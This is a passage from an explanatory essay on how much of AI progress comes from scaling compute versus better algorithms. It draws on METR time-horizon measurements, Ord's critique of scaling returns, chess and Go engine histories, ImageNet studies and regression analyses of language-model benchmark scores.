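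The team tested open models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model, the largest Qwen3, was getting fewer than half of its running totals right. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than small ones with nearly the same first-step score. This is the paper's best evidence for the timing claim, since a test of single steps would have shown almost no benefit from scale. The gains did not seem to diminish with size, but the team did not fit a scaling law because it had at most four sizes per family.

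The simple formula failed because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. With a clean record, very large models stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns, so greater size largely solved the problem with long inputs. But even models with over 200 billion parameters still tended to follow one mistake with others.

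Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did avoid this problem, and their accuracy held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, failed at four words, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Having a model answer many times and taking the majority answer helped only slightly.

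Reasoning also uses extra compute, but it does so while the model is answering, and the pretraining formula doesn't count that compute. The longest lists therefore can't be attributed to pretraining scale alone. The task is also artificial. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real work. In many real tasks, a worker can also notice a mistake and undo it.

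### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has measured the length of tasks AI can complete in more realistic work. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Then it runs AI agents (models with tools that can act over many steps) on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the human working time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

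The original 2025 study found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time with more tasks and got 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then the tests were too easy to separate the best models, and the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

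METR has since added much longer tasks and published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

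Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, whereas the step-accuracy calculation above gave growth of 17%. For step accuracy alone to produce a tenfold increase, mistakes per step would have to fall by 90% in a year. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting reducible loss by 90% takes ten billion times the compute. So larger pretraining runs cannot be the main reason time horizons have grown so fast, at least through this mechanism. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better methods and a growing ability to recover from mistakes must account for most of the difference. Some of these also use a great deal of compute, so the gap is stronger evidence against pretraining scale as the main cause than against compute as a whole.

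Accumulated slips evidently don't explain every failure on long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which fits the step-accuracy account. But if slips struck at random, GPT-5 should succeed about half the time on every task near its horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Random slips can't explain the third that it always failed. Some of these tasks evidently contain a part that the model cannot do, and completing them requires a new ability rather than greater accuracy on each step.

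The trend may also be narrower than it looks, because METR's standard tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on that kind of work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for the same reason. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

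In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a harsher comparison with work inside AI companies. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single ability score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, into time horizons at 80% success. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. Some gap is to be expected, because METR says that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an employee who knows the project, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but a widening one would mean that horizons on internal work double more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

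### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord sees the same scaling laws as evidence of poor returns. In the 2020 results, loss fell by half, from 6 to 3, while compute rose a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, an exponent of 0.050 means that the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Ord points out that computer scientists tend to regard problems with far lower powers as impractical. He makes a similar point about OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model. Its scores on a mathematics contest rise in a straight line only because the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. He told 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, that "probably it's game over" after two more halvings of the error.

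The millionfold figure is out of date. Halving the *reducible* loss takes about 1,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.1, and about 90 times with Hoffmann's 0.154. If compute grows fivefold a year, either increase takes only a few years. But halving the *total* loss, which includes the irreducible part, gets harder as the loss falls and eventually becomes impossible. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, no amount of compute could reduce a total loss of 3.6 to 1.8. This floor also explains why the 2022 curve bends on Ord's kind of chart. Ord takes the bend as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law, but the reducible loss can still follow a power law exactly.

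Ord's broader argument survives these corrections, because steady progress still requires exponentially more compute. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year, and notes that this lowers the constant but leaves the exponent unchanged. Progress can therefore stay steady only while the inputs keep multiplying. At current rates, the 55% fall over five years would mean multiplying the training budget about 500 times.

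He concludes that progress has been impressive per year but poor per dollar. Companies could afford to continue because they had started from small budgets and because the possible benefits were enormous, up to replacing more than half of human labor. He also allows that a model's value might rise much faster than its technical scores. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers generally pay people for their time, so an AI system that can handle tasks twice as long could be worth far more than its extra fraction of a percent in accuracy suggests. Scaling could therefore be profitable even though it is inefficient. The two sides disagree less about how much scores improve with scaling than about how much those improvements are worth to a buyer.

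### Does growth look exponential only on some scales?

In the table of step accuracy, the models' compute grows very rapidly, their accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.55%, and their task length grows by a steady percentage. Someone could use this same series of models to argue that AI is stalling, by plotting accuracy, or that it is heading for a takeoff, by plotting task length.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. Without such units, statements such as "ability is growing exponentially" or "this model was a small step" have no fixed meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from METR's data. It reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, and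 finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Defenders of the time horizon can answer that the trend does not depend on fine details of the method. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fit was much the best. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. These checks make it likely that horizons measured in human hours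 have grown exponentially, but they can't establish that going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from 20 to 40.

The objection weakens the claim that gains are "small" in one year and "large" over several, because a 15% cut in reducible loss may be a trivial gain in one skill and the difference between failure and success in another. It is less of a problem for the date on which one method overtakes another. If ability depends only on loss, the method with the lower loss is ahead however ability is measured, so the catch-up times of 2.2 and 9 years stay the same.

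### When ability feeds back into research

Strictly speaking, gains compound only if each one helps produce the next, which could happen if AI systems do AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation into AI progress at Anthropic. It found that AI ability there, measured on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index, improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted, but the public version of their report leaves out the evidence for this.

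Cotra estimates how much more research labor it would take to double the speed of AI progress. AI ability depends on both better methods and training compute, so if only the methods sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally and only labor increases, speeding up discovery by some factor takes the square of that factor in labor, or four to nine times as much. Cotra guesses that the figure today is nearer ten, because new ideas get harder to find. So much labor is needed mainly because the compute for experiments and training doesn't speed up with it.

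## Chess, Go, speech and image recognition as long-run tests

Sutton drew his lesson from four fields but gave few dates and no measurements. Other researchers have supplied some, mostly for chess and Go, where programs get Elo ratings from their match results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, and a player rated 200 points above can expect about 76%.

### How long the reversals took

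Chess programs took 40 years to progress from playing a full game to beating the world champion. The record in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) starts in 1957 with Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later, the first program to enter a tournament drew one game and lost four. The chess master David Levy saw no point in a formal match against a program until 1977. In 1997, Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The computing power behind chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year, or about 400,000-fold over the four decades.

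Go programs that relied on human knowledge of the game stayed weak for a long time. In one 1990s contest, the smallest head start with which a program had beaten strong teenage players fell from 17 stones to 13. In 2006, programs began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, and reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined this search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, ten years after the change of method and 46 years after the first Go program. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had doubled about every year since 1990, so it grew roughly a thousandfold between 2006 and 2016.

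Some of that increase came from sudden spending. Thompson and colleagues found that hardware costs for Go programs peaked in 2008, when the developers of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo. In chess, hardware costs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

Speech recognition has the poorest records of the four. By Sutton's account, in a 1970s contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones, which did much more computation and learned from recordings how sounds and words follow one another. But the contest's leading system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, belongs partly to each camp. Its designers wrote in pronunciation and grammar, but it worked by searching a large network of possible sentences. By 1976, it could understand sentences from a vocabulary of about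 a thousand words. Statistical programs became standard in the 1980s. Rogers (2026) quotes a joke by Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, that the recognizer got better every time he fired a linguist. It is unclear how much extra compute the switch to statistical programs required.

In image recognition, the reversal came in a single contest. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes an email from Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting in the late 1980s. These networks slide the same small filters across the whole image. LeCun wrote that in the 2012 ImageNet contest, Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15% error when everyone else got 25%, using "my good old convolutional net". The team had written very efficient code for graphics chips and spent eight months trying tricks to improve its network, AlexNet. By then the method was more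 than 20 years old. If its users' compute had doubled every two years, as OpenAI found for prominent systems before 2012, they had about 3,000 times as much in 2012 as in 1989. They also had over a million labeled photographs, which nobody had in 1989.

Most of these waits were far longer than any research cycle, but the gains built up much as Sutton described. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points in chess. If compute grows 38% a year, that is 34 points a year. A program 34 points stronger than last year's version would score about 55% against it, an edge that is easy to miss in a short match. After five years of such gains, the program would score 73% against the original, and after ten years it would score 88%.

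Chess programs also improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 that exceeded ten years of ordinary progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years. Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion was largely the result of gradual improvement that had brought programs up to his level, although it looked like a breakthrough.

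### Compute's share in five fields

Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go and three fields that Sutton did not mention. For each, they collected records of performance and the computing power used to achieve it, then fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute. They measured compute's share of progress as the fraction of the variation in performance that this line accounts for.

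| Field and measure | Change with 10 times the compute | Share of variation | Data points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess, Elo rating | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go, Elo rating | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead, error in °F | about −⅓ | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding, score out of 100 | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration, successful wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

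In every field, equal gains required multiplying compute by the same factor, as with the scaling laws for language models. The estimates of compute's share of progress are harder to trust, because software improved over the same decades as hardware, and fitting a line to compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power.

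The paper also gives two reasons to think that compute caused the gains. First, engineers in these fields test the effect directly. Weather forecasters considering a faster computer, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Second, the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power, which would be strange if it did not help. Both are good evidence that compute helps, but neither shows that it caused 88% of the historical gain in chess.

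The protein figure is the weakest. Of about 200 papers, only five gave enough information to estimate compute, and one of the five systems was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, whose design also differed greatly from that of earlier systems. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits rapid progress in protein folding to combining machine learning with knowledge of the field, such as its symmetries. The oil figure covers only one of the four companies the researchers intended to include. It also applies only to what remained after they removed a downward trend caused by the easy wells running out.

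Weather forecasting supports the claim about compute's share of progress but fits Sutton's argument badly. Forecasting programs rely heavily on human knowledge, because they solve equations that physicists wrote down, yet they have also used an enormous increase in compute. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Forecasters could put the extra compute to good use because they had the physicists' equations. Learned weather models have since become serious rivals, but they train on records that the physical models helped to compile.

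### Grace's estimate of software's share

Grace found a more even split between hardware and software in 2013. She surveyed six areas: satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), board games, factoring, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. Software gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total. In chess, where programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, she put hardware's share at roughly half.

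She took the total improvement and subtracted what faster hardware should have contributed. For chess, that depends on how much strength a faster computer adds, and her evidence on this was noisy. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other. He found that each extra level of search, which requires about six times the speed, added about 200 points, with smaller gains above a rating of 2,000. When the Swedish rating list moved to much faster computers in 2008, its programs gained 120 points on average. On equal hardware, a later version of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points higher than the version that had led in 2006.

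Grace's estimate for chess is therefore a judgment from scattered results, whereas the 88% comes from a large set of records. But she at least tried to separate the two causes. She recommended obtaining old programs and running them on modern hardware, which would answer much of the question.

### Old chess programs on new computers

In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment on the sources of progress in chess engines. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* separates three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. To tell them apart, he proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. The first would use the old program's hardware, to find how little compute the new program needs to win. The second would use new hardware, to find how much extra compute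 the old program needs.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, could examine, to imitate slower machines. The program seemed to match Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the test with measured chess speeds instead of general processor ratings, which moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about nine years of hardware progress. Stockfish needed roughly 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, while Deep Blue examined 2,000 times as many every second. The comparison is loose because programs do different amounts of work on each position, and ratings of computers and people come from different pools.

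The experiment also measured how much computing power adds to the strength of a fixed program. Cutting Stockfish from 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, a factor of 16, lowered its rating by 97 points. The same cut from 68,000 to 4,300 lowered it by 899. A tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds about 750 points on a very slow machine and about 80 on a fast one, so the figure of 242 can't be constant for chess.

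Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tested how much extra compute helps an older program by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, good home processors became about eight times faster at chess, but the old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. With eight times as much, it gained 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that includes many programs, or 30% of the 631-point gap when Stockfish plays only itself. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split between hardware and software gains could differ at tournament speed.

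Over a longer span, compute's share was smaller still. Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, was rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, while Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a modern PC. When the two played 1,911 games on the same modern hardware, Rebel drew 18 and won none. That result implies that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or 23% of the gap, and that software accounted for the other 77%.

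In these tests, compute's share fell from 30–50% over eight years to less than a quarter over 25, the opposite of what the timing claim predicts. It fell because an old program gains less from each further doubling of compute. But the result depends on the level of play. To match the program that won the 1995 computer championship, Stockfish 8 needed about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner had used, while computers had become more than 1,000 times faster, so hardware contributed more at that level. At the level of today's best programs, software contributes more, because the old programs can hardly play that well on any machine.

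Christiano's third source, software suited to bigger computers, probably explains some of the difference. The newer software's advantage was about 50-fold at the 1995 level. When Rebel examined 16 million positions per move, Stockfish 13 matched it with only 20,000, an 800-fold advantage. The two figures come from different pairs of programs, so the increase is only suggestive.

All of these tests also count only the compute that a program uses during play. Stockfish's developers test changes by having it play thousands of fast games, which would have been impossible on 1995 computers. The small neural network in Stockfish 13 also had to learn from a great many positions. Some of the 77% credited to software therefore depended on compute that the experiment did not measure.

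The omission is larger in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that KataGo, a modern program, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while considering only one line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. KataGo's strength comes from training. Thompson and colleagues compared Go programs by the speed of their hardware and did not count training compute, so their 49% may understate what compute contributed to Go.

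Leela, the chess program that relies most on learning, lost to Stockfish in each of the last six finals of a leading computer championship, as Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, points out in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*. He asks whether the hardware was fair, since Stockfish could use 512 processor threads and Leela eight graphics chips, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

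### Image recognition after 2012

For image recognition, researchers have measured training compute directly. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI (2020) trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had in 2012, which means the number needed halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost about 11-fold over the same period.

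A fixed target allows a clean comparison, but this one is easy by later standards. As in chess, newer methods may have a larger advantage at levels the old method could never reach.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law to published ImageNet results instead of using a fixed target. Their law predicts accuracy from compute, data and the year of the method. To divide the credit, they averaged how much each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. Order matters a great deal in chess, where faster hardware adds little to an old program but may add more to a new one. Better algorithms and more compute contributed about equally to the ImageNet gains. The algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months.

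Halving every nine months gives a gain of about 650-fold over seven years, against the 44-fold that Hernandez and Brown measured. The two results are compatible because the range of halving times is so wide, and a halving every 25 months would give only a tenfold gain. These figures describe the image classifiers of the 2010s and are no guide to today's language models, but they make it unlikely that compute alone drove the field's progress in the years after AlexNet.

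### Human design inside the winners

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people still contributed as much as before, but to different parts of the work. For example, convolution builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks expected that learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label its training pictures. Brooks considers it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

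Sutton partly anticipated the point about convolution, writing that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". So the dispute is about how much knowledge a designer may build in. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that excludes wrong answers without excluding right ones. Convolution mostly meets that test, but earlier hand-designed features, such as descriptions of edges, did not, and networks that learned their own features beat them.

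Convolution was later overtaken as well. Nottingham's *the bitter lesson six years on* describes the Vision Transformer of 2020, which cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them. It has no built-in rule that neighboring pixels matter most, but it outperformed convolutional networks once it was trained on more than 300 million images, over 200 times as many as AlexNet had. This is the best example of the timing claim in image recognition, because a piece of human knowledge helped for eight years and then more data and compute made up for its absence. It also supports Brooks's point about cost, since few university departments could train on that scale.

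Brooks thought that relying on more computing power was not a sustainable way to make progress, mainly because of its cost. He warned that Moore's law was slowing, that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that a self-driving car needed 2,500 watts for computation while a brain runs on 20. He was right about who could afford the training runs, but seven years later companies are still multiplying their budgets.

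He also objects that networks may need millions of examples to learn what people can learn from a handful, and may still make mistakes that no person would. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Max Welling, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in an April 2019 reply that designers need to build in little human knowledge when data is plentiful, but must build in more when it is scarce. Chess and Go are extreme cases, because the rules let a computer generate as many perfectly scored games as it can play. Those rules are also human knowledge, but they contain no strategy, so they hardly count against Sutton's account of how Go programs improved. Driving and medicine have no comparable set of rules. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes,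 gives an example from particle theory in which ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless until somebody builds in the symmetries.

On the separate question of what to work on now, the computer scientist Floris den Hengst (2019) argues that hand-made features showed early on what data-driven vision could do, and that practical systems like these attracted the datasets and funding that general methods later depended on. If so, the time spent on knowledge-based programs was not simply wasted, even where general methods outperformed them.

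### Which fields get measured

Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot, and progress is easy to measure in any field with a benchmark. She trusted competitions more than examples chosen afterward. Chess may also be unusual because of its long record. A second commenter on Christiano's post argued that a field with a long, consistent record must have progressed slowly, through many small tricks, while a problem solved by a single idea would leave no such record.

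Thompson and colleagues went beyond Sutton's list, but they too studied fields that use large computers, where compute was always likely to matter. None of these studies includes fields where researchers tried scaling and gave up on it. The evidence is therefore better at showing how scaling succeeds than how often it does.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not fully accept large language models as a success for his argument, though they look like its greatest one so far. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. Patel (2025) concluded in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that Sutton's essay recommends finding methods that make good use of compute, rather than simply using as much of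 it as possible.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and both call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a model has to keep updating its approximations.

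Rogers agrees that language models are a doubtful example. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* treats their reliance on human text as a gap in the usual argument. In a related talk, she asks why developers also have to scale up data and adjust its mixture to suit the benchmarks if more compute is the solution.

Compute can account for progress whatever a model learns from, so none of this affects the claim about compute's share of progress. But it does change the prediction about timing. If human text is a form of built-in knowledge, Sutton's argument implies that language models are ahead only in the short term, and that programs that learn from experience should overtake them as compute grows.

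Go provides a precedent for Sutton's prediction. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from human games, and the following year AlphaGo Zero surpassed it by learning from the rules alone. For the prediction to hold, the same must happen in fields where nobody can write down the rules.

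## How much of language-model progress is due to compute

For chess, a hobbyist can run a 1990s program on a modern computer and see how much the hardware improves its play. The same test is very expensive for language models, because it requires training an old design again at today's scale. Most researchers have therefore worked from published records of each model's scores, training compute and release date.

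### How a regression divides the credit

Researchers usually fit a regression, a formula that predicts a model's ability from the logarithm of its training compute, its release date and sometimes its developer. The coefficient on compute is the gain from ten times more compute among models that share a date and a developer. The coefficient on the date is the gain over time among models with equal compute, and researchers count this gain as algorithmic progress.

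Newer models also tend to use more compute, so the effects of date and compute overlap. Researchers divide the overlap with Shapley values, the averaging method that Erdil and Besiroglu applied to image recognition. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the differences in scores, the date alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. If compute is counted first, it gets 40 points and the date adds 10. If the date is counted first, it gets 30 points and compute adds 20. On average, compute gets 30 points and the date gets 20. This is a reasonable way to split the overlap, but it can't show which factor was responsible.

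*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a simpler method. It estimates how much time newer models save on professional tasks, subtracts its estimate of the time saved by models with more compute, and counts the remainder as algorithmic progress. It compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. But the remainder also includes gains from other sources, such as users' growing skill. And a plot of time saved against compute alone includes any gains from better methods that arrived along with the extra compute, as the straight lines for chess did.

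### 809 models and one exam

Mertens and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, after a correction for lucky guesses. Their formula is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder.

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which suits exam scores because they can't go above 100%. The period term has a separate value for each of three time periods, and the developer term has one for each of ten well-known developers and for groups of smaller ones. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

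They estimated b at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88 powers of ten, which is the 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithmic progress. In the regression, all of that gain had occurred by the middle period.

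Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft needed about 60 times less compute than a typical small developer for the same score, and DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than one at the 10th.

To see what drove progress, the team compared the best model from the first period with the best model from the last. They also compared the first model to reach a fixed, modest score with the smallest model to reach it later. The table gives each factor's contribution in log-odds.

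| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose 55 points, from 30% to 85%. Compute contributed more than 55 points, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from its compute, date and developer.

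### Why the same study gives both 32% and 80 to 90%

The 80 to 90% figure is the share of a top model's score that comes from its compute under the formula. That share is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for most of the score because it grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models.

The 32% is compute's Shapley share of the differences among all 809 models. Release period and developer explain another 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. Compute's share is low partly because most of the models are adapted versions of 211 base models, and the team generally assigned each version its base model's compute. Compute can't explain why one version scores higher than another with the same amount. Among models from the ten well-known developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

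Both figures could therefore be correct, but the larger one has weaknesses. The first is its starting point, Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, four months after the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 is evidently missing from the first period, since it would otherwise have been the top scorer. The 5,000-fold increase thus runs from a mid-sized open model to one of the largest closed ones. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Set against 7.5-fold shared progress, a 5,000-fold rise in compute makes up 81% of the combined growth on a log scale, while a 13-fold rise makes up 56%.

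The second is that extra compute seems to help larger models less. Mertens and colleagues found that b was 0.47 for the larger models of the well-known developers, compared with 1.10 for the smaller ones. At 0.47, compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 instead of 2.9, which is about two thirds of the rise. Shared progress becomes about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 61 models, but those models are the most similar to the ones at the frontier.

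The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The team repeated the analysis without those figures and still found compute to be the main source of frontier gains. On a test of hard mathematics, compute accounted for about three quarters of the top scores, and shared methods improved 11-fold.

The data end in March 2025, on an exam where the best model already scored 85%. They also leave out ten reasoning models because there were no reliable figures for the compute those models use while answering. Including them makes frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. Nearly all leading models now reason, so the 80 to 90% estimate applies to a type of model that is no longer at the frontier.

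### The best model or the cheapest one

Compute's contribution depends heavily on whether the question is how the best model improved or how a given ability came to need less compute. For the second question, shown in the right-hand column of the table, the contribution is negative. The smallest model scoring above 15% needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the beginning, and almost 8,000 times less if small developers are included. Better methods and data made up for the reduction, with shared progress and developers' own techniques contributing about equally. This is unsurprising, because any fall in the compute needed for a fixed score counts as algorithmic progress by definition.

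Some of the fall comes from how researchers count compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that researchers typically count only the compute used to train the small model and omit the compute used to train the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A company with no larger model to learn from could not have done this with so little compute.

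The target matters too, as it did in chess. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition could vary about tenfold between easy and hard targets.

### An earlier estimate based on loss

Before the work of Mertens and colleagues, the standard reference was *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their losses on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text. They started from a scaling law and assumed that each parameter and each word of training text became more useful at a steady yearly rate. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

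At roughly that rate, better algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, so on a log scale it accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute. The team's Shapley analysis attributed 60 to 95% of progress to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. However, the 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and the data show no gain close to that size. Part of it also reflects growth in compute, because some methods help more as compute increases.

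The same study shows how much the period matters. In this table, scaling includes both larger models and more text.

| Models compared | Credit to scaling | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
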